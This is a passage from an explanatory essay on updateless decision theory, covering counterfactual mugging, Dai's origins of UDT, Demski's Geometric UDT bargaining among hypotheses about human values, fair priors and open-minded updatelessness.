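| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Paying after only one result gives the same gamble as paying in the original problem. Always paying is better than never paying however the coin lands, so it scores higher under both E and G. The versions of you who see heads and tails would agree to always pay even if they bargained and each could insist on keeping their money. Under those terms, the version who sees tails would veto the original deal.

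If an agent considers only the result it has seen and treats Omega's prediction as beyond its influence, it refuses both times and gets nothing. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts. Leong thought that once we do, the symmetry of the coin makes it natural to pay in the original problem too.

A commenter objected that you can have a selfish reason to pay in the new version. You and your counterpart on the other side of the coin probably reason alike. If you pay, Omega has probably predicted that your counterpart would pay too, so you get $10,000 in the actual world. In the original problem, paying earns you nothing in the actual world, so you can consistently pay in the new version and refuse in the original.

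Leong accepted this and suggested that Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that paying after one result wouldn't guarantee paying after the other. People who always pay would still gain $9,900 or $9,800. In 2026, Leong published *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma*, in which Omega asks for only $1 but does $1 million of damage to anyone it predicted would have refused after the other result.

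Raising the stakes doesn't resolve the commenter's objection. If your choices after the two results are correlated, you can pay $1 for the selfish reason that it probably saves you $1 million. If they are independent, paying costs you $1 and changes nothing in your own world. You would then have a reason to pay only if you evaluated the policy as a whole, which is what Leong wanted people to do with the example.

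Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates all-upside cases, such as Leong's, from mixed-upside cases, such as the original problem, in which an updateless agent loses after one result in order to gain after another. Demski thinks we probably want agents to be updateless in all-upside cases, but that mixed-upside updatelessness fails under logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. If Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that pays must disregard the digit even after calculating it, while keeping enough of its mathematical knowledge to understand the problem. Demski sees no clear line between what the agent should disregard and what it should keep.

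If a policy is better than refusing in every outcome, both averages prefer it to refusing. Their verdicts on paying can differ only in mixed-upside cases, where paying is better than refusing in some outcomes and worse in others. These are also the cases where Demski doubts that we can make updatelessness work.

### How updateless decision theory began

Dai's doubts about independence started in a June 2009 post about a different kind of uncertainty, called indexical uncertainty, in which people know what the world is like but not where or when they are in it. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

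If exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to work, then pressing A or B gives a 50% chance of success, provided that you and the copy press the same button. Pressing C guarantees success. Since you don't know whether you're the original, C gives you an even chance of either vaccine, and you prefer that to getting either one for certain. Independence seems to forbid this preference. We can remove the conflict by describing outcomes in terms of what happens to both of you, but then the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

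Nesov replied in the comments that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, each with a different agent. Each agent can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other wants. Before anyone knows which world is real, each agent's expected value is 0.5 if both serve themselves and 1.5 if both serve each other. The trade only works if each agent can tell whether the other would keep to the deal, as Omega can.

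One participant objected that an agent can't produce anything of value to someone who doesn't exist in its world. Nesov answered that people care about what happens after their deaths, when they won't be present. This example shows that an agent's values can extend to worlds it isn't in, but it doesn't show that they must.

Nesov suggested that agents should make one global decision about a whole strategy and treat each act as part of it. Two months after the June post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) presented the theory later known as UDT. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai said that the June discussion had informed the theory.

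In Dai's theory, an agent is an algorithm that takes its memories and observations as input and returns a decision, and each possible world is a program that may run this algorithm in several places. In counterfactual mugging, the algorithm runs when Omega asks for the money and also, in effect, when Omega predicts the answer. The agent's choice of output for "tails" therefore affects what happens whether the coin lands heads or tails. The agent never explicitly updates, and it ignores a world only if its present choice makes no difference there.

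In the most general form of the theory, the agent's utility function covers what happens in all possible worlds together. Dai noted that it can be split into a probability and a separate utility for each world if the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others. The theory doesn't require this independence, so it allows preferences like Ann and Ben's.

Dai averaged arithmetically over the coin results when applying UDT to counterfactual mugging. Dai also used expected utility for cases where an agent can't work out the mathematical consequences of its choice. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible consequences and maximizes expected utility. Dai called this a "temporary placeholder" until someone solved the problem of how to handle mathematical uncertainty. In the 2026 comment, Dai gave this as an answer to Garrabrant's remark that stating UDT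 in terms of expected utility was strange, and said that the problem was still open as far as Dai knew.

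## Bargaining between hypotheses before any observation

An agent that chooses its whole policy by its prior can choose a very bad one if the prior is strange. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a prior that gives even odds to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on Earth as an updateful agent would. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega, however strong its evidence that it is on Earth.

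Few agents would take lizards this seriously, but Demski thinks an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior gives some weight to many odd worlds. A commenter objected that updateful agents have the same problem with a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can lower an updateful agent's probability for such a god, whereas an updateless agent always goes by the prior. Another commenter expected that lizards who reward an act would cancel out those who punish it. Demski agreed that the post had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel.

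Garrabrant and a forum user called Diffractor both suggested treating the possibilities as parties to a bargain. Demski turned the suggestion into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT*, posted on 6 November 2025.

### Puppies and rainbows

In the main example, an AI has to learn what people want. Its builders think people value either only rainbows or only puppies, with even odds. The AI will find out which within three seconds of starting up, and it can then fill the universe with either. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, while a universe full of puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

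What an updateless AI does depends on whether each hypothesis about human values counts only what happens in its own world or what happens in both. The expected values are:

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever people turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

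In the first column, the AI does best by learning what people value and making it, so it behaves as if it updated. In the second column, always making rainbows is worth nothing if people value puppies and 200 if they value rainbows, because the rainbows in puppy-world count too. The average is 100, which is more than 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after finding out that people value puppies.

Diffractor named hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbors". The value of one world can depend on another because a world can contain facts about what would have happened elsewhere. For example, somebody in puppy-world might simulate rainbow-world in detail, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. Someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules) even when nobody is running it has nosy values. One could give all nosy hypotheses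 zero probability, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy.

### The rule

Geometric UDT has three steps, all of which come before the agent observes anything:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Work out the policy b that an updateful agent would follow, and use it as the disagreement point.
3. Choose the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over b.

In symbols, the agent maximizes

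Π (E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, b])

where u is the agent's utility and Π multiplies over the hypotheses. The average is arithmetic within each hypothesis and geometric across them, as in Garrabrant's scheme. Demski also offers a version that uses the probabilities as exponents:

Π (E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, b])^P(Hᵢ)

Probability already affects the first version through the fallback, because an updateful agent acts on the hypotheses its evidence favors. As with moral theories, the exponents make the result depend less on how one divides the prior.

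Raising a number below 1 to a small power makes it larger, but this doesn't affect the ranking of policies, which depends only on the ratios between gains. A commenter had worried that it would make the exponents favor improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1.

In the nosy version of the example, an updateful AI makes whatever people value, so the fallback is worth 100 on the rainbow hypothesis and 90 on the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows adds 100 on the first and takes away 90 on the second. Always making puppies does the reverse. Making some of each in either universe doesn't help, because every extra rainbow replaces some puppies. No change benefits one hypothesis without hurting the other, so the AI keeps the fallback.

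The rule ranks this policy and its opposite equally, since rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world are also worth 100 and 90. Even a slight preference for one's own world under either hypothesis would rule out the opposite policy.

A commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive score under this formula, so an AI that made nothing would score 9,000, while the fallback would score zero. As in ordinary bargaining, one has to exclude every policy that does worse than the fallback on any hypothesis.

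### A trade between worlds

Bargaining changes the AI's behavior only if some policy improves on the fallback. Suppose each world is better suited to making what people in the other would value:

| | Value of rainbows made there, if people value rainbows | Value of puppies made there, if people value puppies |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow-world | 100 | 80 |
| Puppy-world | 200 | 40 |

Both hypotheses are still nosy. The updateful fallback is worth 100 on the rainbow hypothesis and 40 on the puppy hypothesis. Making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world raises these values to 200 and 80, so the gains are 100 and 40 and their product is 4,000. No mixture of policies gives a higher product. Ordinary UDT would instead make rainbows everywhere, because that has an expected value of 150, compared with 140 for the trade.

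The trade gives both hypotheses twice what they would get from an updateful AI, but it looks very odd to the people involved. If they value puppies, the AI learns this and then fills their universe with rainbows, because it would have made puppies in another universe, which may not exist. The trade is good for them only if they care as much about that other universe as about their own. If the builders overestimated how nosy human values are, meaning how much people care about what happens in other universes, the AI will have failed to give people anything they wanted. If each hypothesis counts only what happens in its own universe, the trade is worthless under both, so the AI makes what people value.

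### The fair prior

Demski calls the prior that the agent really believes its honest prior. In the example, the honest prior gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Under this prior, the trade is a mistake because making only rainbows has a higher expected value. But an agent with a different prior would choose the trade. If w is the weight on the rainbow hypothesis, making puppies in rainbow-world is better when 80(1 − w) exceeds 100w, and making rainbows in puppy-world is better when 200w exceeds 40(1 − w). Both conditions hold for any w between 1/6 and 4/9. Demski calls a prior that supports the bargain a fair prior.

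Such a prior always exists if the agent can randomize, because the bargain is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one hypothesis without doing worse on another. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, as with the deals open to Dai's two AIs. Demski takes this from results known as complete class theorems, and Demski's earlier post *Complete Class* uses the same style of argument to defend utilitarianism for groups. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows a similar result for agents in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. They reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities.

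This is why Demski describes Geometric UDT as consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, unlike Garrabrant's rule. The two rules differ less than this suggests. Alice and Bob's plan to fall back on Atlanta also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, as long as Alice's weight is at least 3/8. But they choose Boston when Bob's chance of the job is 10%, which requires Alice's weight to be at most 3/8. No fixed weights produce both choices, except through a tie at exactly 3/8, so they violate independence. Fair priors also depend on which policies are available, so an agent that applied Demski's rule separately to each problem could violate independence too. Geometric UDT avoids this by bargaining once, over a policy for everything the agent might ever face.

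The fair prior also doesn't always determine what to do. In the original nosy example, the only prior that supports the fallback gives rainbows a weight of 9/19. With that weight, all four policies have the same expected value, so the agent still needs the bargain to choose among them. It can then describe the result as expected utility maximization.

An agent with a fixed fair prior can still learn. Suppose hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and assigns probability Hᵢ(o) to observation o. If its utility counts only what happens in its own world, its stake in what the agent does after seeing o is proportional to wᵢ × Hᵢ(o), so hypotheses that predicted o well have more influence on that action. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) reports a similar result for a machine that serves several people. Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough if the people share a prior, but if their beliefs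 differ, the machine's priorities have to shift toward those whose beliefs fit its observations. Nosy hypotheses, which also count what happens in other worlds, interfere with this shift in influence. For example, the puppy hypothesis assigns zero probability to finding that people value rainbows, but it still counts the puppies made after that finding.

### Paying Omega

In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent should pay depends on how we divide the possibilities into hypotheses. Suppose utility is linear in money. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so refusing is the fallback if bargaining fails.

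If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying is a loss for tails. Heads benefits but has nothing to offer tails in return, as Demski noted in 2024. The bargain therefore excludes paying, and the agent refuses.

If a single hypothesis covers both results, there is only one factor in the product, so the agent pays, just as under ordinary UDT.

In an intermediate case, the agent is unsure how biased the coin is, and each possible bias is a separate hypothesis that covers both results. Paying is better than refusing under a hypothesis only if the probability of heads under that hypothesis is more than about 1%. So the agent pays if every hypothesis meets this condition and refuses if any does not, however improbable that hypothesis is.

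The outcome of the bargain also depends on the fallback. In the 2024 post, Demski considered an agent with $500 that Omega visits up to five times, always about the same coin. Demski multiplied the agent's final wealth on heads by its final wealth on tails, which treats having nothing as the fallback. Paying twice gives the highest product, 20,500 × 300, or 6.15 million, compared with 6.10 million for paying three times. With the updateful fallback, where the agent has $500 on either side without a deal, it never pays.

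Demski hoped that paying Omega might be part of a larger bargain, in which each side loses some games and wins others. Using a new coin for each game doesn't achieve this if every sequence of results is a separate hypothesis. If the coins land tails in the first game where a policy would pay and in every later game, the agent pays at least $100 and never receives anything. With ten games, always paying has an expected gain of $49,500, but one such sequence, with a probability of 1/1,024, is enough to prevent the bargain. Bargaining does lead the agent to pay in the symmetric version, where Omega asks after either result, because both sides gain.

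Lizard World has a similar effect. The two hypotheses here are Earth, which covers both results of Omega's coin, and Lizard World, where the lizards reward updateful policies. The fallback policy is updateful, so the agent gets the reward in Lizard World without a deal. Paying Omega would gain $4,950 on Earth but lose that reward, so the agent refuses.

The rule works better against lizards who want something an updateful agent on Earth wouldn't do, such as giving up apples. The fallback then includes eating apples, so giving them up would be a loss on the Earth hypothesis. The agent won't do it unless Lizard World can provide something valuable by Earth's values.

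### Opposed hypotheses

Demski's main worry was about hypotheses with opposite values. Suppose we add two hypotheses to the trade between rainbow-world and puppy-world. On one, people want the AI to use as much energy as possible, and on the other, as little as possible. If the trade doesn't change how much energy the AI uses, both new gains are zero, so the product is zero and the rule ranks the trade and the fallback equally. If the trade changes the amount of energy, one of the new gains is negative and the rule excludes the trade. Using probabilities as exponents doesn't change either result.

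A commenter asked whether one such pair really spoils the whole bargain, even though ignoring it would help the other hypotheses and leave the pair no worse off, and Demski thought it does. Leaving out hypotheses that can't gain from any acceptable policy would fix the case where the pair is unaffected, but not the case where one member loses.

If the set of hypotheses is so broad that every utility function in it has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on another for all of them. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. The post suggests bargaining only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values. But the reason for bargaining was to guarantee that every hypothesis does at least as well as under an updateful AI, and the excluded hypotheses lose that guarantee.

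Treutlein shows that with larger sets of parties, Nash bargains among agents in separate universes are sometimes unstable, because a subgroup could do better by making its own deal. This problem is less serious for hypotheses, because a subgroup of them can't be separated from the agent that holds them.

### Whether making only rainbows is a mistake

A commenter on Demski's post thought that ordinary UDT gets the nosy example right. The commenter reasoned that if it doesn't matter which universe contains the rainbows or puppies, the AI has no reason to find out which universe it is in and should make whichever takes fewer resources.

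Demski answered that the even odds could mean two things. If people care about rainbows and puppies equally, the AI should make rainbows. But if the odds express uncertainty about what people truly value, maximizing those true values would be better, and Geometric UDT comes close to doing so if the AI learns well. Demski argued that people can know this policy is better by their true values without knowing what those values are.

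The commenter asked whether this still holds if both hypotheses are nosy, and it appears not to. If people truly value rainbows in both universes, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and Geometric UDT only 100. If they truly value puppies, always making rainbows is worth 0 and Geometric UDT 90. Geometric UDT is therefore worse under one hypothesis and better under the other. It is at least as good under both only if we count just the universe people are actually in, but people with nosy values also care about the other one.

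The remaining argument is for caution. Always making rainbows risks a complete loss, and Geometric UDT gives up a chance at 200 to avoid that risk. Demski suggested that one might justify this caution by refusing to assign exact probabilities to values, or by taking Garrabrant's approach further.

Another commenter proposed changing the AI's goal so that it makes its own acts match the values it observes, instead of trying to make the right things happen in every possible universe. That would bring back the first version of the example, where ordinary UDT learns without bargaining. It works only if people don't mind what happens in other possible worlds. When Demski considered "nice neighbors" as a name for hypotheses that count only their own world, a reader objected that such neighbors wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured.

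### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski presents Geometric UDT as an explicit model of some ideas from *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. The post is about agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of every relevant possibility. These agents learn which of several hypotheses is true and also think of new ones. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new hypothesis, it works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of that hypothesis at the start. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. A closed-minded agent ignores the new hypothesis.

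Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice faces a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if she would dare whatever happens, which gives her 0, and dares if she would swerve in response, which gives her −1. A crazy predictor always dares, and against one Alice gets −10 for daring and −1 for swerving. Always daring is therefore best if the prior probability of a crazy predictor is below 1/10.

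Suppose Alice plans always to dare because she has never thought of crazy predictors. Seeing the predictor dare makes her think of them. If she decides that she should have given them a probability above 1/10, open-mindedness requires her to swerve. But a normal predictor can foresee this and dare on purpose to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be safe from such tricks and also follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer following that policy, even if others can sometimes exploit the agent.

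Geometric UDT gives a different answer if the normal and the crazy predictor are separate hypotheses. An updateful Alice swerves when she sees the predictor dare, and swerving is worth −1 under both hypotheses. Always daring instead would gain 1 under the normal hypothesis and lose 9 under the crazy one, so the bargain rules it out, even if only one predictor in a million is crazy. In general, the rule allows an agent to depart from updateful behavior only when this doesn't lower the expected utility under any hypothesis. This is a much weaker kind of updatelessness than Dai's, and it leaves out hypotheses the agent hasn't thought of, because they have no factor in the product.

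In the 2024 post, Demski had considered a different compromise, called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows UDT with a prior updated only on its older observations, such as those at least a year old. If Omega returned every week to ask for payment over the same coin flip, such an agent would pay for a year and then stop. Demski didn't firmly endorse this compromise, and used it mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn.

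The objection that only updateless agents are reflectively stable applies to this compromise too. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents are stable either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results showing that several versions of UDT are stable under certain conditions.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, last edited in May 2026, lists no post on the subject after Demski's from November 2025. A commenter on the 2024 post has proposed a different division, in which an agent is updateless about physics but learns about logic. Such an agent could keep paying Omega when the bet is on a coin toss, but would eventually stop paying when it is on a digit of pi.
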